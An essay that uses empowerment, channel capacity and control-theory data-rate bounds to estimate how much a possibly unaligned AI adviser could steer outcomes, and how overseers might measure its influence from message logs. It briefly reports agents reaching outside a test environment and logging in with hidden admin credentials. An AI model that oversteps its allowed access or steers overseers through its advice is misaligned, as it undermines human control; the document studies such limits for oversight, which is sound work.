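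*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* describes a stricter arrangement for mathematical proofs. A program checks the AI's proof, reports only whether it is correct, then discards it. The AI can't get a false theorem accepted or gain anything by choosing one valid proof over another, so its only remaining choice is whether to withhold a proof. The same method works for any yes/no question where a program can quickly check the evidence for a "yes", such as whether a circuit with certain properties exists. But the recipient learns only that the circuit exists, not its design. They could work out the design by asking about one detail at a time, but then the AI could steer them towards the circuit it prefers by withholding some of the proofs.

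## Empowerment as a measure of what an adviser could bring about

Limiting the list of answers an adviser can give bounds how far it can raise the chance of one particular event. Empowerment is a broader measure that reflects how many different outcomes an agent could choose to bring about, and how reliably. *Empowerment*, a 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, proposed it as something that any animal or robot might usefully try to increase. Sugar gives a bacterium more options, status gives a chimpanzee more, and money gives a person more. Strategy in the board game Othello improved once players realised the value of having many available moves.

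Counting available actions isn't enough, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have several possible results. Klyubin and his co-authors therefore treat the actions as the input to a channel and what the agent later senses as the output. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel. Most later papers use the state of the world as the output, which gives

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s),

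where s is the present state, A is an action or a sequence of n actions, S′ is the state n steps later, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing A.

For example, a robot in the middle of a grid can step into any of four neighbouring cells, so *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives it 2 bits of empowerment. In a corner, two of the four moves leave it standing still, so it has three possible results and 1.58 bits. If it is boxed in on all sides, it has zero bits.

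Touchette and Lloyd measure control with the same quantity as empowerment, but without the maximum. They write it as H(X′|x) − H(X′|x,C) and call the second term the control loss, the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the controller has chosen. For the valve mechanism that fails 10% of the time, the control loss is 0.47 bits. Their model covers a single step, while empowerment can cover any number of steps.

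### Computing the maximum

If every action has only one possible result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different results. Otherwise, the standard way to compute it is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts how often the agent takes each action. Suppose a dam operator always obeys the message "leave it shut" but obeys "open it" only half the time.

1. Start with both messages equally likely. The gate then opens 25% of the time.
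2. For each message, calculate the KL divergence of its own results from the overall results. This is 0.42 bits for "leave it shut" and 0.21 bits for "open it".
3. Multiply each message's probability by 2 to the power of its divergence, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. "Open it" falls from 50% to 46%.
4. Repeat until the probabilities stop changing.

Here they settle at 40% for "open it". Both divergences are then 0.32 bits, which is the capacity. At every stage, the capacity lies between the average divergence and the largest one, so the calculation can stop when those two are close enough. After the first round, they are 0.31 and 0.42 bits.

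The algorithm needs to know how likely each result is after each action. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) points out that robots usually have to estimate this by sampling, which makes the calculation too slow to run while they operate. The number of action sequences also grows exponentially with the number of steps. With eight possible actions at each step, there are about a billion ten-step sequences.

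### From the message to the outcome

For an adviser, the input is the message and the output is what eventually happens. When the world starts in state x, the adviser's capacity is max I(M;Y|x). The message affects the outcome only through the recipient's action, so the data-processing inequality gives

I(M;Y|x) ≤ I(M;A|x) ≤ log₂ |A|,

where |A| is the number of actions open to the recipient. An adviser with a thousand possible messages has at most 3 bits of capacity if its reader can only replace one of eight modules. For the same reason, the adviser's capacity can't exceed the recipient's own empowerment.

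This cap can be very loose. An engineer who will paste any 100-character command into a terminal has about 657 bits' worth of possible actions. A manager who can only approve or reject a proposal has 1 bit, but that cap applies only if someone other than the adviser wrote the proposal. If the adviser wrote it, the adviser's words also reach the people who carry it out, so their possible actions count too.

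The cap also applies to each decision separately, so the total grows with the number of decisions. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) puts the limit at T log₂ |A| bits for someone who acts T times, chooses from |A| actions each time, and sees the results along the way. A person who takes advice on one ten-way choice every day could therefore give an adviser up to about 1,200 bits of empowerment a year.

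These figures assume a known starting state. If a technician can turn an eight-position dial but can't see it, the eight possible turns from any given position lead to eight different final positions, so the adviser's capacity is 3 bits. If the adviser can't see the dial either, and every starting position is equally likely, no turn makes any final position more likely than another, so the adviser's capacity is zero. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) calls this second capacity context-free empowerment, because it averages over states before measuring the effect of the actions. If the technician can see the dial and will set it to any number the adviser names, both capacities are 3 bits.

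### How often the recipient follows the advice

Suppose an adviser recommends "yes" or "no", and the recipient follows the recommendation 90% of the time. If they do the opposite the rest of the time, the capacity is 0.53 bits, the same as for the valve sensor. If they follow it only 60% of the time, the capacity falls to 0.03 bits. Both figures depend heavily on what the recipient does when they don't follow the advice.

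| When not following the advice, the recipient | Follows 90% of the time | Follows 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Does the opposite | 0.53 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Tosses a coin | 0.71 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Does neither | 0.90 bits | 0.60 bits |

In the last row, anyone who sees a "yes" or a "no" can be certain that the adviser recommended it. Ruiz-Serra and his colleagues give an example of this kind, in which an interface carries out each of two goals 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a recognisable way. The outcome then provides 0.9 bits of information about the goal, while a 90% success rate alone guarantees only 0.53 bits.

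Capacities this small can still matter. The 0.03-bit adviser can raise the chance of a "yes" from 40% to 60%, which is a large change if "yes" opens the dam. An adviser whose recipient follows 10% of its recommendations and does the opposite of the rest has the same 0.53-bit capacity as one whose recipient follows 90%, because it can recommend the opposite of the choice it is trying to bring about.

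The rates also have to describe how the recipient responds to advice. A doctor who agrees with a diagnostic program in 90% of cases may have reached the same conclusions independently, in which case the program's capacity could be zero.

### Influence along a chain of people

Advice often passes through several people before anyone acts on it. The data-processing inequality implies that the whole chain can carry no more information than its lowest-capacity step. If each person passes on a yes/no recommendation correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, the capacity is 0.53 bits after one person, 0.32 after two, 0.08 after five and 0.008 after ten. If each person is correct 99% of the time, the capacity after ten people is 0.56 bits.

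John Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem*, named after the children's whispering game, describes what happens in very long chains. Information about the original message can't increase from one step to the next, and it can't fall below zero, so it must approach a limit. Near that limit, each step loses almost nothing, so later steps pass on the surviving information almost perfectly. Wentworth shows that perfect conservation requires some feature of each message to determine the same feature of the next with certainty. In the whispering game, players may garble the words but preserve the length of the message, because they reproduce length fairly reliably.

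In an organisation, a manager's impression of a report may be lost after two conversations, but a figure in a spreadsheet or a ticked box on a form can pass through twenty offices unchanged. A long chain of people therefore reduces an adviser's influence much more if they retell its advice in their own words than if they forward it.

Copying is an exception that Wentworth calls "the big loophole". He imagines cutting two pieces of string to match the length of a third, then two more to match each of those, and so on, with a small independent error in every cut. After many rounds, no single string is reliable, but the average length of all the strings in a round stays about as informative as a single copy of the original, because the errors largely cancel out. Similarly, if an adviser tells five people its recommendation and each reports it correctly 90% of the time, the majority report matches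 the recommendation 99% of the time and carries 0.93 bits. This works only if their errors are independent, and five people with the same prejudice may all make the same mistake.

One reader called the mathematics "pretty tautological", since it shows little more than that information can't keep falling forever. The criticism is fair for advice. The theorem doesn't give the size of the limit or the number of steps needed to reach it, so a figure for a real chain has to come from the error rate at each step. The theorem also assumes that each person hears only from the one before, which fails if anybody can ask the adviser directly.

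### What an adviser could do and what it does

Capacity is a maximum over everything the agent might do. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that it measures what an agent "may (but not necessarily)" send through the channel. Belikov likewise describes empowerment as a property of the state, the environment's dynamics and the available actions, whatever policy the agent follows. The mutual information that an agent's actual behaviour produces, which he calls on-policy empowerment, can't exceed the capacity. Averaged over the states that an agent encounters, on-policy empowerment is close to what other researchers call effective empowerment.

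An adviser can have a large effect even when its effective empowerment is low. If it tells the operator to open the gate every time, its effective empowerment is zero because its message never varies, yet the town floods. Ruiz-Serra and his colleagues point out that when someone pursues a known goal in a fixed way, nothing they do is random, so their actions generate no information beyond what the goal already implies. They conclude that maximising information flow and pursuing a goal are "opposite activities", since the first requires randomness and the second tends to eliminate it.

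A low capacity therefore shows that no choice of messages would let the adviser select reliably among many outcomes, while a low effective empowerment shows only that, at present, the adviser's choice of message in a given situation makes little difference to what follows.

### Estimates for language-model agents

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) estimated the effective empowerment of AI agents that act through text. They hoped to measure general ability without writing a test for every task. Earlier theoretical work gave them some reason to expect this to succeed. If all states of the environment are equally likely to be worth reaching, and the agent is roughly rational, its effective empowerment sets a minimum for its average reward.

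Empowerment here is I(aₜ; s* | sₜ), the information that an action aₜ carries about a later state s*, averaged over the states sₜ the agent encounters. The later state is a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely. Estimating this by counting how often each action leads to each state doesn't work for text, because two descriptions of the same position, such as "the agent is at x=2, y=1" and "the agent stands at x,y = 2,1", would count as different states.

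The method, EELMA, first converts each piece of text into a list of numbers that captures its meaning. It then trains a neural network to pick out the real future from a set of random futures taken from other runs. The network does this once with only the present observation and once with the agent's action as well. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores, which reflects how much the action helps to predict what comes next. The estimate is approximate and can be negative, although true effective empowerment can't.

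The researchers tested EELMA on two games for which they could calculate the true empowerment: a small grid with obstacles and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between rods. The estimates for individual states had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values, where 1 would mean that both put the states in the same order. When a language model reworded the descriptions, EELMA's typical error on the grid was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for direct counting.

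In both games, agents with higher empowerment tended to earn more reward. Removing the instruction to reason before acting cut empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.

The results were more mixed in realistic settings. The team tested four models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B) on WebArena, a set of imitation websites. The rank correlation between empowerment and reward was 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the four sites, but the two were unrelated on the shopping site, where the tasks also required reasoning about prices. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39. Simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, had correlations of no more than 0.16.

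The reward in these comparisons gives less credit to slower successes, and empowerment tracks this reward better than it tracks the plain success rate. On the imitation Reddit, o3 completed 17% of tasks and GPT-4o-mini completed 5%, but o3's estimated empowerment was slightly lower (0.39 bits against 0.42).

Some high empowerment scores came from behaviour that was useless for the task. In 40% of its runs on the imitation Reddit, Qwen visited real websites outside the test, which raised its empowerment but not its success. In τ-bench, a simulated customer-service job, larger models had higher empowerment on airline tasks. But on retail tasks, where all the models failed more than 90% of the time, smaller models had higher empowerment because they made up many different invalid commands and got a different error message for each.

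In the test most relevant to safety, the researchers hid the login details for a shop's administration panel on another page and gave no reward for finding them. GPT-4o, with a memory of one step, logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid details scored an average of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. Empowerment might therefore help flag when an agent gains access to something important, without anyone having to list such moments in advance.

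### Adapting the estimate to a system that only advises

Song and his colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture indirect influence over what other agents believe, decide and do, which is the only kind of influence an adviser has. The definition of empowerment can cover this influence, because other people are part of the environment, but the later state would have to include what the recipient did and what happened as a result.

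Transcripts alone aren't enough to estimate an adviser's empowerment. What an adviser writes strongly affects what the user types next, so one that often changes the subject would score high even if nobody ever acted on what it said.

The present state would also need to include whatever the recipient already knew. Otherwise, the estimate could attribute outcomes to the adviser that result only from the situation it was asked about. The adviser's messages would also have to vary between similar situations, because the estimate is zero if the answer is always the same. Such data would be hard to collect, and estimating capacity would further require knowing the effects of messages that the adviser has never sent.

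### Distinguishable outcomes and important ones

The main objection to empowerment is that it measures how many outcomes an agent can tell apart or bring about, but not how much they matter. Klyubin and his co-authors noticed this at the start. Under their measure, an animal's ability to produce a visible flash in the dark would be worth keeping whether or not the flash is useful.

Ruiz-Serra and his colleagues prove the objection by comparing two robots, each of which helps a person with four possible goals over three steps. The first robot gives the person a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or do nothing, so they have eight options per step and 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment in total. The second robot lets the person achieve whichever goal they like. They can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or none at all, which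 makes 13 possibilities and log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore give them the switches.

One remedy is to measure only the outcomes that matter. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does this with a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state count. If the sensor records only which goal the person has reached, the switchboard's score drops to zero and the helpful robot's is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. This fixes the example, but somebody has to decide what matters, which empowerment was meant to avoid. The number of bits still doesn't measure the stakes, just as it didn't for the dam.

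The choice of sensor is especially important for an adviser, because the original definition of empowerment counts only what the agent itself can perceive. Klyubin and his co-authors accept that a person who makes a neuron in their own brain fire, but never perceives the result, has no empowerment over that neuron. Likewise, an adviser that never learns what happened has no empowerment, even if its advice flooded the town. A limit on harm therefore has to measure the adviser's effect on outcomes that matter to the people affected.

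In the proof, measuring over a longer period widens the gap between empowerment and importance. Over ten steps, the useless board has 30 bits of empowerment and the helpful robot has 5.4. A longer period may still help in other cases, since money or a password matters because of the options it opens later, and the results on passwords partly support this.

I think the objection rules out using capacity to score how powerful or dangerous an adviser is, but not using it as an upper limit.

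 Ruiz-Serra and his colleagues prove that anyone who can reliably achieve many different goals must have a high capacity. If N outcomes exclude one another, and an adviser aiming at a random one of them succeeds with probability P, where P is at least 1/N, its capacity is at least

log₂ N − h(P) − (1 − P) log₂(N − 1).

An adviser with 1 bit of capacity can therefore bring about a randomly chosen one of 1,024 outcomes at most 16% of the time. This limits how versatile the adviser can be, but it doesn't constrain an adviser with a single fixed aim, which may need no capacity at all.

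### Training assistants to empower the user

Several researchers have trained assistants to increase the empowerment of the people they help, so that the assistants don't have to guess what they want. Early versions worked in simple grid worlds and video games. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to programming assistants, which often begin with a useful suggestion and then go on to write code the user didn't want.

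The method starts with human-written programs and cuts each off at a random point. A language model estimates how predictable the rest is, and the assistant learns to write only the longest continuation whose probability stays above a set threshold. In practice, it completes routine code and stops when the programmer has a real choice to make.

In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% less of what they had accepted. In tests with a language model in the programmer's role, the success rate on difficult problems was on average 192% higher than with a conventionally trained assistant. These results show that stopping at decision points helps, but the method uses predictability as a stand-in for empowerment, so the results are only indirect evidence about empowerment.

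An adviser's capacity to influence outcomes can be as high as the empowerment of the person it advises, so giving that person more options raises the upper limit for both. For example, a programmer who can build more in a day can also build more of what an assistant suggests. If the assistant leaves the unpredictable choices to the user, it has less actual influence over those choices but keeps its capacity to influence them.

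## How many bits per unit of time it takes to hold a system on course

People who consult an adviser every week can use each answer to correct whatever went wrong after the last one. The question is then how much information the adviser has to keep supplying. In *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, Nair, Evans and colleagues ask what the lowest rate is, in bits per unit of time, at which feedback can stabilise a given system, which here means keeping it within some fixed distance of its target.

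### Why the one-step theorem can't be divided by time

The Touchette–Lloyd theorem limits the entropy reduction in a single step to B + I(X;C). Adding up I(X;C) over all the steps in a day can give too high a daily limit, because successive reports can repeat the same information. Suppose a valve is equally likely to be open or shut and has a 10% chance of changing position over a day, and an adviser reports its position every hour. Each report on its own carries 1 bit, which adds up to 24 bits a day. Since the valve is nearly always where it was an hour ago, each report adds only 0.04 bits to the one before, or about 1 bit a day.

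Shorter intervals make the overcount worse. Touchette and Lloyd point out that I(X;C) doesn't shrink to zero as the interval does, so dividing it by the interval gives a rate that grows without limit. Their definition of open-loop control also fails, because a controller that no longer observes the system is still correlated with it when its past actions helped determine the system's current state.

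Their solution is to measure everything relative to the record of past control actions, C_past. The theorem for the step from time t to t + Δt becomes

H(X_t | C_past) − H(X_{t+Δt} | C_past) ≤ B_t + I(X_t; C_t | C_past),

where B_t is the corresponding open-loop reduction. The last term counts only information that the past actions don't already contain. Dividing by Δt and letting it shrink gives the rate form,

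Ḣ_closed ≤ Ḣ_open + İ,

where Ḣ_closed and Ḣ_open are the rates at which entropy falls with and without new observations, and İ is the rate at which new information arrives.

Touchette and Lloyd add that the limit must exist, and it may not. If the adviser reports on the valve every minute, the new information rises from 1.0 to 1.7 bits a day, because the reports also show more precisely when the valve moved, and it keeps rising as the reports become more frequent. In 2012, Cao and Feito still listed the continuous-time limit of their own results on repeated control as an open problem. This difficulty doesn't arise for separate rounds. Cao and Feito's formula implies that the total entropy removed by information can't exceed the entropy of the whole record of actions, which is at most 52 bits for a year of weekly yes/no decisions.

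Holding a system steady means keeping its entropy constant, so Ḣ_closed is zero. The rate form then requires İ to be at least the rate at which uncertainty would grow without new observations.

### The data-rate theorem

For linear systems, this requirement becomes an exact threshold. In a linear system, each step multiplies a deviation from the target by a fixed growth factor, and there may be several such factors for deviations in different directions. The data-rate theorem states that a controller can stabilise the system only if it receives

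R > Σ log₂ |λᵢ| bits per step,

where the sum covers every growth factor λᵢ of size 1 or more. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003), in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, credit Nair and Evans with showing that this rate is both necessary and sufficient. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) lists Tatikonda and Mitter's version among the more general ones.

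The proof is short when the system has a single growth factor a. Suppose a spacecraft's distance from its planned path doubles every week unless someone corrects it, so a = 2. Random disturbances also push it up to 50 km either way each week. Only the adviser can see where the spacecraft is, so the ground crew must rely on the adviser's messages to decide how to fire the thrusters.

Let L be the width of the range of positions the crew considers possible.

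1. The adviser picks one of N messages. This divides the range into N parts, and at least one part is no narrower than L/N.
2. The crew fires the thrusters. This moves the range but doesn't change its width.
3. Over the week, the range stretches by a factor of a, and the disturbances widen it by a further Ω, here 100 km.

The new width is therefore at least aL/N + Ω. If N is larger than a, the width can settle at Ω/(1 − a/N); otherwise it grows forever. Since R = log₂ N, the condition N > a is the same as R > log₂ a, so an error that doubles every week takes more than one bit a week to control.

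| Possible messages each week | Bits per week | Largest possible deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No limit (51,150 km after ten weeks) |
| 2 | 1 | No limit (500 km after ten weeks) |
| 3 | 1.58 | 150 km |
| 4 | 2 | 100 km |
| 8 | 3 | 67 km |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 50 km |

The spacecraft starts exactly on course, and the adviser and crew use the best possible code. One bit a week is too little to hold the spacecraft on course indefinitely, but over ten weeks it reduces the worst-case error by a factor of about a hundred. Above the threshold, the benefit of extra bits diminishes quickly. The crew could also hold the course with yes/no answers if the adviser sent one every six days, because the error grows by a factor of only 1.81 in that time.

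Sahai and Mitter's *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization of a linear system* gives a similar example with a growth factor of 1.5 and disturbances of up to half a unit in either direction. One bit per step, indicating whether the state is above or below zero, is enough to keep the state between −2 and 2 forever. The formula above gives the same width, 1/(1 − 1.5/2) = 4.

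When a system is unstable in several directions, the bit rates needed for each direction add up. Growth factors of 2 and 1.5 per step together require more than 1.58 bits per step. Directions in which deviations shrink by themselves don't reduce this total. If errors double in one direction and halve in another, the region of possible positions keeps the same area but grows longer and thinner with each step, so the controller still needs more than 1 bit per step.

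The theorem assumes that disturbances can fall anywhere within a range. Sahai and Mitter mention an exception in which the growth factor is 4 but each disturbance is either +1 or −1. The formula gives a minimum of 2 bits per step, but 1 bit is enough because a controller that knows the starting state and its own past actions is uncertain only about the latest disturbance. The threshold is also different when the controller doesn't know the growth factor exactly. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) expresses that threshold in terms of how uncertain the system's parameters are.

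In a nonlinear system, the growth factor varies with the system's state. *Invariance Properties* explains that keeping such a system near a balance point takes the same bit rate as keeping the linear system that approximates it there. For linear systems, staying near a point, staying within a region and returning from anywhere all have the same threshold, but for nonlinear systems they are separate problems.

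### When messages can go missing

Channel capacity is defined for a sender and receiver that can wait. Repeating a bit about sixty times makes it almost certain to get through a channel that corrupts a tenth of its signals. But if the adviser sends one message a week, that takes over a year, and by then the spacecraft's error has doubled sixty times.

Suppose instead that the link to the ground crew loses 30% of messages, but every message that arrives gives the exact position, so the link's capacity is unlimited. The chance that the last k messages were all lost is 0.3ᵏ, and by then an uncorrected error has doubled k times. Each extra week without a message contributes 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 times as much to the average deviation as the week before, so the total stays finite. For the average squared deviation, which gives more weight to rare large errors, the factor is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and the total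 grows without limit. Whether the link is good enough therefore depends on how much weight the crew gives to rare large errors.

Sahai and Mitter's anytime capacity takes the delay into account. The receiver keeps a running estimate of every bit sent so far and revises it as new signals arrive. The anytime capacity is the highest rate at which bits can be sent while the chance of still being wrong about a bit falls fast enough as the bit gets older. Stabilising a system with growth factor a requires an anytime capacity of at least about log₂ a. How fast the chance of error must fall depends on the kind of stability required. To keep the spacecraft's average squared deviation bounded, the chance of error has to fall by a factor of about four for each week of a bit's age.

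Sahai and Mitter prove that this condition is necessary, and also sufficient if the sender can see what the receiver received. An adviser in this position needs to know whether the recipient heard and followed its last message. Unreliable recipients can therefore limit an adviser more than you would expect from their average error rate, but only when the situation worsens quickly compared with the time needed to notice a mistake and repeat the advice.

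### What precision costs

The data-rate theorem gives the minimum information rate needed to stop a system from running away, but not how much more is needed to keep the system close to its target. That minimum is zero for a system that wanders but doesn't run away.

Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, derive a bound that covers both cases. Imagine a controller that has kept a system in a steady state for a long time and then suddenly stops. The entropy begins to rise at some rate, Ṡ_p, the passive entropy rate. The bound is

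İ ≥ Ṡ_p,

where İ is the transfer entropy rate from the system to the control action, roughly the rate at which the system's history supplies information about the next action that past actions don't.

The proof treats each instant as a correction followed by a passive change. In a steady state, the correction must remove as much entropy as the passive change adds. A known correction shifts the state without changing its entropy, so removing entropy requires information. The bound assumes that what the uncontrolled system does next depends only on its present state. It also assumes a steady state, and Leighton and colleagues leave the problem of moving a system to a new state within a time limit for future work.

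A simple example is a single bit that flips at random, such as a valve that, left alone, changes position once a week on average. To keep the valve shut for a fraction ρ of the time, a technician needs at least (2ρ − 1) log₂(ρ/(1 − ρ)) bits of information a week.

| Share of the time that the valve is shut | Least information needed (bits per week) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 0.49 |
| 90% | 2.5 |
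| 99% | 6.5 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 |

One bit a week allows at most about 78%. A technician who checks the valve weekly and shuts it if necessary achieves 72%, so an ordinary inspection comes fairly close to the limit.

To keep the valve shut 90% of the time using the least information, the technician should occasionally open it on purpose, about once in every nine weeks that it spends shut. This makes each action a less reliable sign of whether the valve had been open or shut, so the actions carry less information. In general, the strategy that uses the least information imitates the system's random changes running backwards in time, at least when those changes don't depend on the state. Nobody would run a valve like this unless information were very hard to get, so real controllers will often use more than the minimum.

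Leighton and colleagues also consider a particle that random forces push around on a sombrero-shaped surface. On top of the crown, the slightest push makes the particle roll off, and the data-rate theorem gives a minimum information rate for keeping it there. In the valley around the crown, that minimum is zero because the particle doesn't run away. But the random forces still move it along the valley, and keeping it near one spot takes more information the closer it has to stay.

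Some useful control needs very little information. In one model of bacteria swimming towards food, speed at low information rates is proportional to the square root of the rate, so a quarter of the information gives half the speed. One estimate is that real bacteria steer with about 0.01 bits per second, or one bit every 100 seconds.

A controller may need no information to make a system less predictable. Suppose a trap pulls a particle towards its centre, and the goal is to spread the particle out more widely than it would spread on its own. The passive entropy rate is then negative, and the controller can achieve the goal by shaking the particle at random without observing it. Similarly, an adviser that wants to disrupt a well-run office might only need to issue random instructions that people follow.

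### Small corrections to a chaotic system

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow quickly, which also means that tiny corrections can have large effects. Touchette and Lloyd demonstrate this with the logistic map,

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ (1 − xₙ).

With r = 3.7825, x jumps irregularly between 0 and 1. If x ever equalled (r − 1)/r, about 0.7355, it would stay there, but any small deviation from this point grows by a factor of 1.78 at each step.

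The controller uses a method due to Ott, Grebogi and Yorke. It does nothing until x happens to enter the interval from 0.725 to 0.745. It then changes r slightly, in proportion to the distance of x from the target, so that the next value lands closer. These changes never exceed about 2% of r. In a simulation, the controller came on at step 50 and held x near the target until it was switched off at step 150, when the irregular jumps returned at once.

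How closely the controller can hold x depends on its sensor. If the sensor divides the line into equal cells and reports which one x is in, Touchette and Lloyd's theorem predicts that x will spread over an interval at least 1.5 times as wide as a cell. In simulations of about 10,000 trajectories, the spread was slightly above this limit. The prediction uses the map's average growth rate over its whole chaotic range, 0.59 bits per step. Near the target the growth rate is higher, at 0.83 bits per step (a factor of 1.78), which may explain part of the gap. Both rates are below one bit per step, so a yes/no signal at every step carries enough information to keep x near the target, provided other disturbances are small.

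Small changes are enough because the controller waits until x comes near the target by itself, and the map's sensitivity then amplifies each correction. An adviser to a volatile market or a closely divided committee may be in a similar position, where a slight change in wording at the right moment affects the result. But this sensitivity also increases the information needed to keep the outcome where the adviser wants it, because errors grow as fast as corrections do.

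### Weekly advice

These results all give the minimum rate of information needed to hold a system in place, so they limit an adviser when it can send little information relative to how fast the situation drifts and nobody else is correcting the drift. For instance, an adviser must send more than 5 bits a week to keep five independent spacecraft like the one above near the paths it chooses. If it can send only 4 bits a week, at least one spacecraft will eventually drift away, however intelligent the adviser is.

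Most advice is far from that limit. Controlling a deviation that doubles every three months takes just over 4 bits a year, which an adviser can supply by answering a yes/no question slightly more than once a quarter. A weekly choice from a menu of ten carries 3.3 bits, which is enough in principle to control an error that grows ninefold every week.

When messages are long, the wait between them matters more than their length. Suppose deviations double every day and new disturbances add up to 1 km a day. If the adviser reports the exact position once a week, the deviation can reach 127 km before the next report, and adding more detail to the report won't reduce it. Allowing only infrequent messages can therefore restrict an adviser's control of a fast-moving situation even when each message is long.

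The limit disappears when the recipient can make the corrections. Suppose the ground crew gets instruments and can remove 60% of any deviation each week before the rest doubles. Apart from new disturbances, the deviation then shrinks by a fifth every week, so the crew can stay on course without the adviser. But if the crew still trusts the adviser to choose the course, a single 3-bit message can select one of eight destinations, and the crew will steer the system there and keep it there.

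A crew without instruments, by contrast, depends on the adviser's messages every week. If the adviser stops sending them, the spacecraft may be more than 50,000 km off course after ten weeks.

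## Estimating an adviser's influence from records of its messages

Anyone who knows how the crew responds to each message can calculate how much the adviser influences the spacecraft's course. An overseer of a real adviser may have only a log of what it recommended and what people then did. Transfer entropy and directed information can be estimated from such a log, and they measure, in bits, how well the messages predict the decisions. Either measure can therefore be high when the adviser influences nobody, or zero when it decides everything.

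### Two formulas

Suppose an exercise app recommends either running or resting each morning, and its user then does one or the other. The mutual information between the recommendations and her decisions is the same in both directions, so it can't show whether her decisions follow the recommendations or the recommendations follow her decisions.

Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000), therefore asked how much one record helps to predict the next entry in another, beyond what the other record's own past predicts. If Mₜ is the recommendation at time t and Aₜ is the decision, the transfer entropy from M to A is

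T(M→A) = Σ p(aₜ₊₁, a, m) log₂ [p(aₜ₊₁ | a, m) / p(aₜ₊₁ | a)].

Here a is the last k decisions, m is the last l recommendations, and the sum covers every combination. The result is the mutual information between the next decision and the recent recommendations, given the recent decisions.

James Massey defined directed information in 1990, building on work by Hans Marko, who had used similar quantities to describe how two monkeys dominated each other. For a log of n days, Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, give it as

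I(Mⁿ→Aⁿ) = Σᵢ I(M₁…Mᵢ; Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁).

This sum uses the whole history, including the recommendation from the same day as the decision. If the app tosses a coin each morning and she always obeys, the directed information is 1 bit a day. Schreiber's formula gives zero for the same log, because yesterday's recommendation doesn't help predict today's run. The two agree if the analyst moves every recommendation back by one day.

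Massey also showed that the mutual information between the log of messages and the log of decisions equals the directed information from messages to decisions plus a similar sum from past decisions to messages. Suppose the user makes each day's decision by tossing a fair coin, and for 100 days the app repeats her decision from the day before. The mutual information is 99 bits, all of it from her decisions to the app's messages.

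### From a log to a number

1. Choose the variables. The decision should be what she did, such as the distance her phone recorded, not what she typed in reply.
2. Choose the lag. Advice to run today should show up today, but advice to enter a race may take months. An analyst who tries many lags and keeps the highest score has to run the same search on the shuffled data in step 5.
3. Choose the history. Suppose she usually trains on alternate days, so that 90% of the time she does what she did two days ago, and the app recommends the same. If the analyst conditions on one past day, the app scores 0.53 bits. With two past days, it scores zero.
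4. Estimate the probabilities. The simplest method is to count. Suppose the app recommends running on half of all days. Whatever she did the day before, she runs on 75% of the days when it recommends running and 25% of the days when it recommends rest. Her decision has 1 bit of uncertainty without the recommendation and 0.81 bits with it, so the estimate is 0.19 bits a day.
5. Test against shuffled data. Reassign the recommendations to days at random, recalculate, and repeat thousands of times. In a 100-day log, only about one shuffle in twenty would reach 0.04 bits, so 0.19 bits is very unlikely to be chance.

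Shuffling can mislead when habits change over time. Suppose she runs on 90% of summer days and 10% of winter days, and the app recommends running at the same rates, but neither affects the other. Over the whole year the two records share 0.32 bits a day, and 0.09 bits remain after conditioning on the previous day's decision. Shuffling across the whole year destroys the seasonal pattern, so the real log scores higher than nearly all the shuffled ones. Shuffling within each season avoids this. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with the same failure in groups of AI agents, whose behaviour changes as they learn.

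### High scores without influence

Now suppose the user wakes up energetic on half of all days and tired on the rest, and runs on the energetic days only. The app works out how energetic she is from how she types, and recommends what she is already going to do. She would do the same if it recommended the opposite. The app still scores 1 bit a day, the maximum for a yes/no decision, and passes any shuffle test.

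Permuter (2008), in *Finite State Channels With and Without Feedback via Directed Information*, counts the messages an agent receives as causing its actions if they help predict those actions. By this test, the app causes every run. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) more carefully describes transfer entropy as a measure of observed correlation, not direct effect.

Schreiber was aware of the problem. In his data on a sleeping patient with breathing difficulties, heart rate predicted breathing better than breathing predicted heart rate, but he noted that both might be responding to an outside trigger. He proposed conditioning on the common cause if it is known. Once the log includes the user's mood, conditioning on it reduces the app's score to zero.

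Judea Pearl's theory of causation states the difference precisely. P(A | M=m) is how often she makes each decision on days when the app happens to send m. P(A | do(M=m)) is how often she would make it if somebody set the message to m regardless of her mood. If the log includes every mood z that affects both the message and the decision, and the message doesn't itself alter the mood, then

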